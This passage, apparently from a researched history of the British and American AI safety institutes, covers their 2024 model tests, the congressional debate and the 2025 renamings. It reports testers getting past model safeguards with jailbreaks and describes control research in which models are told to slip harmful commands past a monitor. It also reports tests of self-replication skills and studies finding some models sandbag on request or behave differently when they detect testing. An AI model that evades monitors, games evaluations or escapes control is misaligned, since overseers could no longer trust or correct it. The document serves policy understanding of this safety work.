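The scores also changed between the two rounds for reasons unrelated to the models. On the apprentice tasks, no model scored above 36% in the Sonnet evaluation. In the o1 evaluation, UK AISI compared o1 with the same four models on challenges it described in the same way, and the best of those four scored 46%. At least one existing model had therefore gained at least ten points in a few weeks, presumably because UK AISI had changed its testing software or its scoring. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned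 that their margins of error did not cover changes in the design of the agent. They also published two scores for o1 on these tasks, 46% in the technical report and 36% in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

US AISI published its biology results, but the British institute chose not to publish its own. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most types of US AISI's multiple-choice questions about practical research. With bioinformatics software, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models and also improved with the software. These results don't show that either model could help someone make a weapon, because answering questions about sequences is only a small part of laboratory work.

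o1 was harder to test. The early version that the institutes received often made mistakes when it tried to use software tools or format its answers. Staff rewrote their instructions and added ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. It also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped to assess the hacking results, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved, but otherwise it performed largely on a par with models already on sale.

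When o1 was released, it ranked first among the 86 models that the research organisation Epoch AI then tracked, and by 2026 it ranked 117th of 240, according to Epoch AI's *o1*.

The institutes did not say in their public summaries how many days they had with either model. They called it "a limited period" and wrote that longer tests with more resources could have changed their conclusions. They expected real users to find ways to get more out of both models and to bypass Sonnet's safeguards more thoroughly. They also spent far less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

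There is no public sign that either set of results changed a release, though either company may have made small changes privately after receiving the findings. The institutes published their findings four weeks after Anthropic released Sonnet and 13 days after OpenAI released o1. Anthropic acknowledged the tests in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, and OpenAI did so in its *o1 System Card* (2024) without including the results. In keeping with UK AISI's founding policy, the institutes did not judge whether either model was safe or fit for release.

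Most worryingly, US AISI got past Sonnet's safeguards with most of the publicly available jailbreaks it tried. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. UK AISI could also routinely get round the safeguards. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that these results and the biology scores raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety.

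Anthropic could reasonably have released the model anyway. The institutes noted that other models had the same weakness, and Sonnet's abilities were mostly similar to those of models already on sale, so holding it back would have removed little danger. This argument weakens as models improve, because jailbreaking a more capable model can lead to more harm. Neither institute had set a level of ability at which a broken safeguard should delay a release.

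## 2024: Who supported institutes without powers, and who objected

Congress was considering whether to write the American institute into law, and on 21 October 2024, 66 companies, universities and other organisations asked congressional leaders to do so before the end of the year (ITI and ARI, 2024). The technology trade association ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) headed the list of signatories. It also included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group whose 2023 statement had placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

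### The common-ground argument

Organisations with such different views could sign the same letter because of an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous and how severe the dangers will be.
2. Measuring what models can do is useful whoever turns out to be right.
3. A body that can only measure and advise costs developers little.
4. Both camps can therefore support such a body now and argue about rules later.

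People disagree about how dangerous AI is and about which harms matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. The Center for AI Safety thinks AI could kill everyone. At a Senate committee session in July 2024, the Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, gave the example of companies using personal data to charge some customers more. The senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas, was worried about faked explicit images and weaknesses in cybersecurity. Testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent won't settle whether companies should use personal data to set insurance prices.

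Some sceptics support the claim that measurement is useful to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a main goal of policy. However, in an earlier essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argued that testing a model on its own has limited value because the harm depends on how people use it. A persuasive email can be marketing or fraud, and the model that writes it often lacks the information to distinguish them. An institute with a small budget has to choose its priorities. Someone with this view would spend much of the money on studying misuse and accidents after release, while someone who fears that a model could deceive its operators would spend it on testing the model before release.

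People who disagree about AI risk must also consider an institute neutral, or its tests won't narrow their disagreement much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and a worrier thinks there is a 50% chance. A test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. If the test finds the ability, the sceptic's estimate should rise to about 30% and the worrier's to about 89%. They still disagree, but the sceptic now has a reason to act. If the sceptic suspects that the testers are biased and raise false alarms half the time, the same result should raise the sceptic's estimate only to about 8%.

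Cantwell made the point about the low burden on companies when she presented her bill to authorise the institute. In a committee session that Forbes put online, she said the bill did "not include any new requirement on companies". The institute would work with whatever developers chose to share. Its tests burden developers little partly because they are short. Longer tests would make the institute more useful by finding more, but they would take up more of a developer's staff time, expose more of its secrets and perhaps delay a release.

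The last step, arguing about rules later, assumes that the institute's work favours neither side, which few of the people involved believed. Those who wanted rules hoped the findings would show that rules were needed. Developers could cite the testing as a reason not to legislate, at least at state level. On the day OpenAI signed its agreement with US AISI in August 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for this testing to happen at the national level. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that week.

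### How broad the agreement was

Organisations that had fought over that California bill still agreed to support the federal institute, which had no binding rules to enforce. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the state could have sued those that did not. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, co-sponsored it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Three weeks later, all five organisations signed the letter in support of the federal institute.

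By other measures the coalition was broad. Its members included Lockheed Martin, the National Retail Federation and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and so had reason to fear limits on releasing them. Cantwell joked that it was hard to get Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, and Palantir, a defence contractor, on the same letter. She meant an earlier letter with more than 45 signatories, which *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) announced two days before the committee met. In April more than 80 organisations had also asked Congress to fully fund NIST's planned AI work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). But xAI, Nvidia and Apple did not sign the October letter, and no trade union did.

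The signatories agreed on a list of activities: research, testing before release, and evaluation of how safe and resilient AI systems were. They agreed much less about why these mattered. The letter did not mention weapons, loss of control or extinction. They based their case on American leadership and warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules for the technology.

The bill's sponsors also had different reasons for supporting it, according to their statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wanted voluntary standards that would encourage innovation "while accounting for potential risks". Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, hoped the bill would help detect fentanyl and improve border security, and she liked a provision for identifying regulations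 that held AI back. Both could support the same institute because the bill did not say what the government should do if a test found something dangerous.

### What the bills would have done

Cantwell and Young introduced the Senate bill on 18 April 2024, with sponsors from both parties. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) would have the head of NIST establish the institute within a year and appoint its director. The institute's mission was to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems, to help the government use AI, and to promote innovation. It could evaluate models and deliberately look for flaws in them, but it would assess the effects of AI systems from public information or information that companies volunteered. A consortium of outsiders would advise it at least every three months.

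The bill gave the institute a basis in law but no right to demand a model. It also contained much that had little to do with safety. The committee's summary of the version it approved lists prize competitions, public datasets, laboratories for developing new materials, and an alliance with other technologically advanced democracies on AI standards.

In September, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, led a House bill that FedScoop described as more "stripped down" than the Senate's. A spokesperson told FedScoop that it would only create a center and a consortium. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024), the House science committee approved it on 11 September by voice vote, so individual votes were not recorded. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic endorsed the bill, as did the Center for AI Policy,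 which wanted much stronger regulation.

The House sponsors called the new body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The name left out "safety", though safety was still one of the body's stated purposes. The Trump administration made a similar change nine months later.

### What Senator Cruz said and did

The most prominent opponent was Cruz. In his opening statement on 31 July, when the Senate Commerce Committee met to amend the bill and vote on it, he said that the existential dangers of AI were "all theoretical". According to the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused wealthy AI companies of exaggerating the danger, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and applauding the resulting bureaucracy. He called this regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the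 body meant to oversee them. He predicted that the new rules would protect large companies from competition and drive innovation to China.

Cruz supported some AI legislation. On the same day, the committee approved his own bill, written with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which would make it a crime to publish faked intimate images of real people and require platforms to remove them. He wanted rules to be "incremental and targeted" at harms that were already happening. This position is coherent, but it does little about dangers that might appear suddenly, which the institute was meant to prepare for.

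His charge of capture doesn't fit a voluntary body very well, because a small company could ignore the institute's guidance without penalty, whereas a compulsory licence can shut out one that cannot afford the paperwork. He had more of a point about staff when he told the committee that "White House political officials and members of big tech" would run the institute. Kelly, the director, had come from the White House, and Christiano, the head of safety, had once worked at OpenAI. But the bill as introduced let NIST choose the director.

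Cruz's strongest argument was that voluntary guidance can become compulsory. NIST's new guide to the risks of generative AI covered environmental effects, and he predicted that agencies would turn it into a standard and force developers to assess the environmental impact of every innovation. Nothing in the bill required this, but President Biden's executive order had already tied developers' reporting duty to NIST's guidance on tests, and a later government could go further. Supporters could reply that this would take another decision by people with the power to make rules, which Congress could oppose then, and that tests might find nothing alarming and so weaken the case for rules.

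He also objected to the values behind the guidance. Besides environmental effects, NIST had listed misinformation and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks. This matters for the common-ground argument because choosing which harms to measure is partly a political decision. The committee conceded this point and accepted a Cruz amendment telling the president to prohibit federal guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. It also accepted one to keep people linked to large technology companies out of AI policymaking, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024).

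Three other amendments failed. The first would have banned compulsory environmental assessments of AI, and the second would have rescinded Biden's executive order. Both lost by 14 votes to 12, with every Democrat against and every Republican present in favour. So Young and Blackburn, who were sponsoring the institute, voted to rescind the order under which the Commerce Department had created it. They could favour keeping the institute without the rest of Biden's policy.

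The third dealt with foreign influence. In April 2024 the Commerce Department had signed an agreement with Britain to align the two countries' approaches to testing, and Cruz complained that almost none of its details were public. The text he read out would have stopped any agreement with a foreign government on overseeing or regulating private AI from taking effect until both chambers approved it, though he described it as a requirement to notify Congress. Cantwell objected that the amendment would hold up joint research with Japan on materials for aircraft, a poor example because research on materials isn't regulation of AI. Her better argument was that the agreements were not binding and helped American ideas spread abroad. The amendment lost 15 to 11, with Young the only Republican to vote against it, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind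 Biden's AI EO* (2024).

The committee then approved the bill by voice vote. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) reported that Cruz had also sought to remove the section establishing the institute, but the committee did not vote on that separately. He said he would oppose the AI bills on the Senate floor unless their sponsors changed them, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024).

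In November, after the election, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit research organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent. American law requires this of people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests. The centre was holding a conference in San Francisco with UK AISI, and its staff had lobbied in Washington. Cruz published the letter through the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

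In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted in full, he wrongly called UK AISI Britain's "AI regulator". He quoted a phrase from its founding paper about enabling the "governance" of advanced AI, but the British government stated in the same paper that the institute was not a regulator. He also claimed that people who worried about AI safety meant disinformation, bias and environmental harm, and that they wanted to censor speech. He wrote that the centre had apparently helped to shape US AISI's draft guidance on misuse, but that draft was mainly about weapons and cyberattacks. His complaint that the administration had not given Congress its agreement with UK AISI was more reasonable, because members could hardly judge whether the agreement was harmless without reading it.

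### Findings without power to act

Other critics feared that the institutes would do too little. An institute without regulatory powers may find a serious fault but cannot stop the developer from releasing the model. Worse, the developer can then mention the government's tests to customers, who may mistake them for approval. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic released its upgraded Sonnet after US AISI had got past the model's safeguards.

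Many people who thought the institute too weak still supported it. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* described limited resources and the lack of a statute as the institute's main constraints. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the survival of its mission but told lawmakers that it needed "sufficient resources and authority", MacKenzie reported.

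Critics were still making this complaint two years after the October letter. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote that safety claims still relied "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by testers they had chosen. That overstates the case, because the British and American institutes had tested many models, but they are right that a developer could still decide whether to let an outside tester in. They proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that no company could choose its own auditor. The scheme would rely on fees from companies that opted in, so a developer could still stay out.

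Defenders of the institutes reply that a company may share more with testers who cannot punish it, and may fix a fault without anyone outside learning of it. They also note that the institutes refused to declare any model safe, which limits how much credibility a developer can honestly claim, and that the institutes' readiness mandate would give a later regulator a head start.

The last reply is probably the strongest, but it depends on whether the weaker body delays the stronger one. In Congress it probably delayed little in 2024, since no bill to license or block frontier models was close to passing. In California, a bill with real penalties reached the governor's desk, and having a federal alternative helped its opponents. False reassurance is also more likely when results stay private, because customers learn that a test took place but not what it found.

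### Why nothing passed

The Senate bill had little time from the start, because the committee postponed considering it from May 2024 until the last days before the August recess of an election year. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, judged that the bills were unlikely to pass before that Congress ended. Supporters hoped to attach them to legislation that Congress had to pass at the end of the year, such as the annual defence bill. The two chambers first had to agree on one text, and their bills were quite different.

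Cruz's opposition made the bill harder to pass. The Senate passes most minor bills by unanimous consent, so a single objection can force its leaders to spend scarce floor time on a bill. In November the Republicans won the presidency and the Senate. Cruz was about to become chair of the committee, and his party had promised to repeal Biden's order, so Republicans had little reason to settle the institute's future with a departing administration. Cantwell formally reported the bill to the full Senate on 18 December, the last action in the official record. The bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

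The institute's lack of regulatory powers made it easy to support but probably also easy to neglect. None of the 66 signatories would lose much at once if the bill failed, because the institute already existed and was already testing models. In October Biden had expanded its role by making it the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing. Most supporters therefore had a weaker reason to insist on the bill than opponents had to block it.

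Some supporters did see the danger. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in TechCrunch that a president who repealed the executive order would also dismantle the institute (reposted in Mesazona, 2024). Trump did repeal the order on his first day back in office, but the institute survived under another name.

A statute would not have guaranteed the institute money, but it would have stopped a commerce secretary from renaming it without another act of Congress if it had kept the wording of the Senate bill as introduced, which said the body "shall be known as" the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. Young and Cantwell tried again in February 2026 with a bill to authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The center's standards would still be voluntary.

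## 2025: Britain replaces "Safety" with "Security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He did not need an act of Parliament, because the institute was part of his department. He promised that its work would not change, but some people doubted this, partly because of what had happened at a summit in Paris that week.

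### The Paris summit

France hosted the third international AI summit, after Bletchley Park and Seoul, and called it the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said there on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", according to the transcript in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies.

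Vance did not mention Britain's institute, but some of his complaints related to its work. He warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, which had built most of the models the institute wanted to test. He also wanted AI to stay free of ideological bias, and he objected to governments keeping adults from opinions that officials considered misinformation. The institute's founding paper had listed bias and manipulation among the harms the institute would study.

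About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States did not. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected harder questions about national security. Downing Street insisted that the decision was about Britain's interest, not about the US. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

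Vance thought that other countries worried too much about danger, while Britain wanted the declaration to deal more seriously with one kind of danger. Kyle's Munich speech was consistent with the British complaint, which makes the official explanation more credible, though Britain may also have wanted to please Washington.

### What Kyle announced

The government explained the new name on 14 February in a press release and a speech by Kyle. Ten days later, Kyle discussed it again in a letter to a select committee and a written statement to Parliament. When several journalists wrote their first reports, they had only the press release, which left out an important part of the speech.

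In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team would study crimes such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the two organisations would assess frontier models' "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses.

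Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. He said the testing was not a barrier to selling a product in Britain, so the institute remained a non-regulatory body.

Much of this continued earlier work. The founding paper of 2023 had already listed models' usefulness to criminals and weapon-makers, though the team working on criminal misuse was new. Tests of models' abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, and of their safeguards, would continue.

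The press release did not mention loss of control. In a Fortune article, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on "AI running amok". That was a fair inference from the press release, but Kyle told the Munich audience that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He again warned of risks from "the models themselves" in his letter and written statement.

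The government announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release, seeking help with economic growth from a company whose models it also tested for danger. Anthropic and a new government unit called Sovereign AI would explore how AI could improve public services and help scientists make discoveries. The government gave no financial terms and said it would seek similar agreements with other companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would keep working with the institute on evaluations.

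### The words on bias and free speech

Kyle and his department described the limits of the institute's work slightly differently each time. Kyle (2025) is a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. On the same day, Kyle published a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

| Text | Words about the institute or its staff |
|---|---|
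| Press release, 14 February | "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" |
| Munich speech, 14 February | "not looking into freedom of speech"; "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" |
| Letter to the committee, 24 February | "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" |
| Written statement, 24 February | "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" |

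The Munich wording would allow scientists to measure whether a model advises working-class users differently, as the researchers did for Bletchley, and leave politicians to decide whether the difference is unfair. The press release would discourage such an experiment, although "will not focus on" is weaker than a ban.

Some commentators read more into the change than Kyle said. ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), a statement from an American think tank's data-policy centre, treated disinformation as one of the excluded subjects, and the technology news site UKTN (2025) included copyright. Kyle mentioned neither in any of the four texts. Disinformation was the more natural guess, since arguments about free speech online are often about false claims.

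In the written statement, Kyle claimed that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always" had. This is hard to reconcile with the founding paper's broad definition of safety, which covered social harms. Meyer also pointed out that the institute had invited grant applications on manipulation of public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services. The government's account changed within ten days. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become" founding principles of Britain's approach to AI, but according to the written statement, national security "will continue to be" a driving principle.

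Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. He did not claim that either would test frontier models before release. The institute's access to unreleased models was hard to replace, so removing bias from its remit probably meant that no public body would check those models for bias.

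### A narrower remit, Washington and social harms

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, defended the change as a matter of emphasis, saying the focus had been on security from the start. ITIF partly agreed, and for that reason thought the new name achieved little. It would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped people use AI. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the title could change as long as the work went on. Carson also thought security and safety went "hand in hand".

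A small scientific body has good reasons to specialise. It can't study every harm well, and people are more likely to trust its findings on weapons if they don't suspect its scientists of trying to settle political arguments. By not studying bias, the British institute also gave critics like Senator Ted Cruz less to object to.

But severity does not explain which harms Kyle included. Fraud was within the remit, though most frauds are no more serious for the victim than an unjust refusal of a loan or a job. Nearly everyone agrees that fraud, child abuse and cyberattacks are wrong, but people disagree much more about what counts as bias. Leaving bias out therefore made the institute easier to defend, whether or not it was the less serious harm.

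Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented the change as an effort to align Britain with the United States, and Meyer made a similar argument. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Kyle spoke three days after Vance and excluded bias and speech, the two subjects Vance had complained about. Axios (2025) also quoted Kyle describing AI as a technology to "supercharge, not suppress". But setting up a new team and arranging work with other public bodies probably took longer than three days, so Kyle had most likely decided on the change before Vance's speech in Paris. He could still have had Washington in mind, because President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January. Whatever the motive, Britain gave up little by sending this signal, since the institute kept its testers and its access to American models.

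Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, told Meyer that bias and discrimination were well-established harms and that the government seemed to be signalling that they were no longer a priority. The government had promised to deal with them through the AI Safety Institute, and he was unsure whether it still had a plan to do so. UKTN reported that Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, had also criticised the change.

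Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, took the work with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She wrote that these models had security flaws and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the prospect that the institute would investigate such risks, but feared that a superficial review might clear military systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators who were insulated from partnerships with industry.

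Kyle had described a narrower task, assessing how frontier models could help people make weapons. A model that is poor at designing weapons may still be too unreliable for a soldier to depend on, and only a separate test would reveal that. If the Ministry of Defence cited the institute's work when it bought a system, outsiders could easily confuse the two kinds of test. Khlaaf's point about independence applied more immediately, because the government had announced its agreement with Anthropic alongside the institute's new name.

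### Loss of control after the renaming

Research on loss of control grew, although it would have been the obvious thing to cut if Kyle had meant to abandon the more speculative dangers.

In March 2025 the institute opened a Challenge Fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000. UKAuthority listed the fund's four priorities as safeguards against misuse, control, alignment, and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. Alignment research tries to make an AI system's goals match what people intend. Control research looks for precautions that would still work if alignment failed and a system tried to get round them. For example, a second model could read each command an AI agent issues and send suspicious ones to a person. Researchers test this arrangement by instructing a model to slip a harmful command past it.

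The institute was hiring for teams on both control and alignment, according to UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. Its staff expected control methods to become unreliable once AI systems were too capable for human checkers to judge what they were doing, so they also wanted alignment research.

In May the institute published a research agenda that, according to UKAuthority, covered autonomous systems, societal resilience and AI's influence on human opinions as well as cyberattacks and criminal misuse. In a post explaining its part of the agenda, the UK AISI alignment team described its subject as systems that pursue a harmful course of action outside human control. This is very close to the danger Meyer thought the government had dropped.

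A larger grant programme, the Alignment Project, followed in the summer. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) reported a total budget of over £15 million for the project, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million each. UK AISI listed the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers.

In December UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests, devoted a chapter to loss of control. Some of the tests covered skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time.

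A model would have to complete many such steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Real models' success rates were below 60% on the later steps, such as installing a copy and keeping it running, and the institute thought them unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

The institute also looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Some models could do it when told to. Staff used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found no models that reasoned openly about underperforming. But in a few cases, a model noticed that it was being tested and behaved differently. This matters for all the institute's tests, because they are meant to show how models behave when they aren't being tested.

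### Weapons, hacking and crime

The institute also continued the security work that Kyle had emphasised. By late 2025 the best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, up from under 9% in late 2023. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which normally require ten years' experience.

In biology, people without expertise tried to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who had a frontier model as for those who had only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the model group succeeded. Writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out, but the institute wrote that novices in its internal studies had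 succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

Safeguards improved unevenly. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

The criminal misuse team, the main addition in Munich, had less public work to show. In February Kyle said he was launching it, but UKTN reported in July that the institute was advertising for someone to lead the work. The December report has no chapter on criminal misuse. Some of the team's work with the Home Office may be secret, so the public record is weak evidence of what it had done.

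### Social harms under other names

In the same report, the institute's chapter on societal impacts covered political persuasion, emotional dependence, and AI's growing use in critical sectors such as finance. It did not cover bias.

Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's director in 2025, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that more than 76,000 people took part in a persuasion study that the institute published in *Science* (Beaumont, 2025). The researchers measured people's political opinions before and after they talked to a model and found that larger models changed those opinions more. Training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

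The institute also studied misinformation, a subject on which Vance had attacked governments. It ran an experiment comparing people who used a chatbot to research political issues with people who used ordinary internet searches. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. Vance might have welcomed this result. It suggests a practical reason to keep such research, which is that it can show a feared harm is small.

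To study emotional dependence on AI, the institute surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. It also studied an online forum for users of AI companions. When the service failed, many users described anxiety or other symptoms of withdrawal, and during one outage the forum received over 30 times as many posts as usual.

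Kyle's claim that the work would not change was therefore mostly accurate. The institute kept studying manipulation, misinformation and other social effects, but its main public report no longer covered bias, which he had explicitly excluded. Beaumont described a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit", which is fairer than Kyle's "always".

### Staff, money and partners

In June 2025 the government's Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the institute would get between £60 million and £80 million a year, compared with about £50 million a year at the start. Later ministers could revise this plan, but ministers seldom increase the budget of a body they mean to close. In December the UK government (2025) described the institute's testing team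 as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

The institute also drew closer to developers. Beaumont reported a new research partnership with Google DeepMind that included shared data and joint publications. The government had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, each including commitments to work with the institute. These closer ties gave Britain something to offer in return for access it could not legally demand, and tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of weaknesses in their biological safeguards. The ties also made the institute less independent as a tester. By then Anthropic was a partner of the government, a funder of the institute's grant programme and a company whose models the institute examined.

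The international network of AI safety institutes that Britain had helped to start also dropped "safety" from its name. By December 2025 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that until December the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The December report gave the public far more figures but, unlike the joint tests of 2024, did not identify models or developers. For example, it said that an expert had broken one leading model's safeguards in ten minutes, but did not name the company that released the model.

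## 2025: The American institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Trump had returned to the presidency more than four months earlier, and the institute had been without a director for most of that time. Britain's institute, by contrast, had received its new name and new remit in a single day.

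### January to May: an institute without a director

On 20 January, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, along with 77 other orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He justified the cancellations by attacking diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and inflation, and mentioned AI only in the list of what he revoked.

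The revocation of Biden's order ended the plan to make developers report on their largest models, for which officials had never issued final rules. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST and Congress had funded it. The voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST had called the first of their kind, also remained in place because they did not depend on the order.

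Three days later Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made global dominance in AI the aim of American policy. He told three advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with that aim. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The order did not mention the institute, so its staff could not tell whether the review would end their work.

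Elizabeth Kelly, the director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. In a farewell post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), she called the institute's mission "vital to the future of AI innovation". The head of NIST had already left, and Trump had not nominated a replacement. Days after Kelly's departure, Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The institute's staff were not in the American delegation, according to Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025).

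Axios also reported, on 19 February, that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its employees. They were probationary staff, who are usually in their first year or two in a job and have less protection against dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some were told verbally that day, although officials had not settled the final number. Most of the new institute's staff were still on probation, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, so the dismissals could have removed most of the institute.

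Elon Musk led the cost-cutting team behind the dismissals, and his company xAI had not joined the institute's consortium. But the team was dismissing probationary workers across the government, so the threat to the institute is weak evidence that anyone had singled it out.

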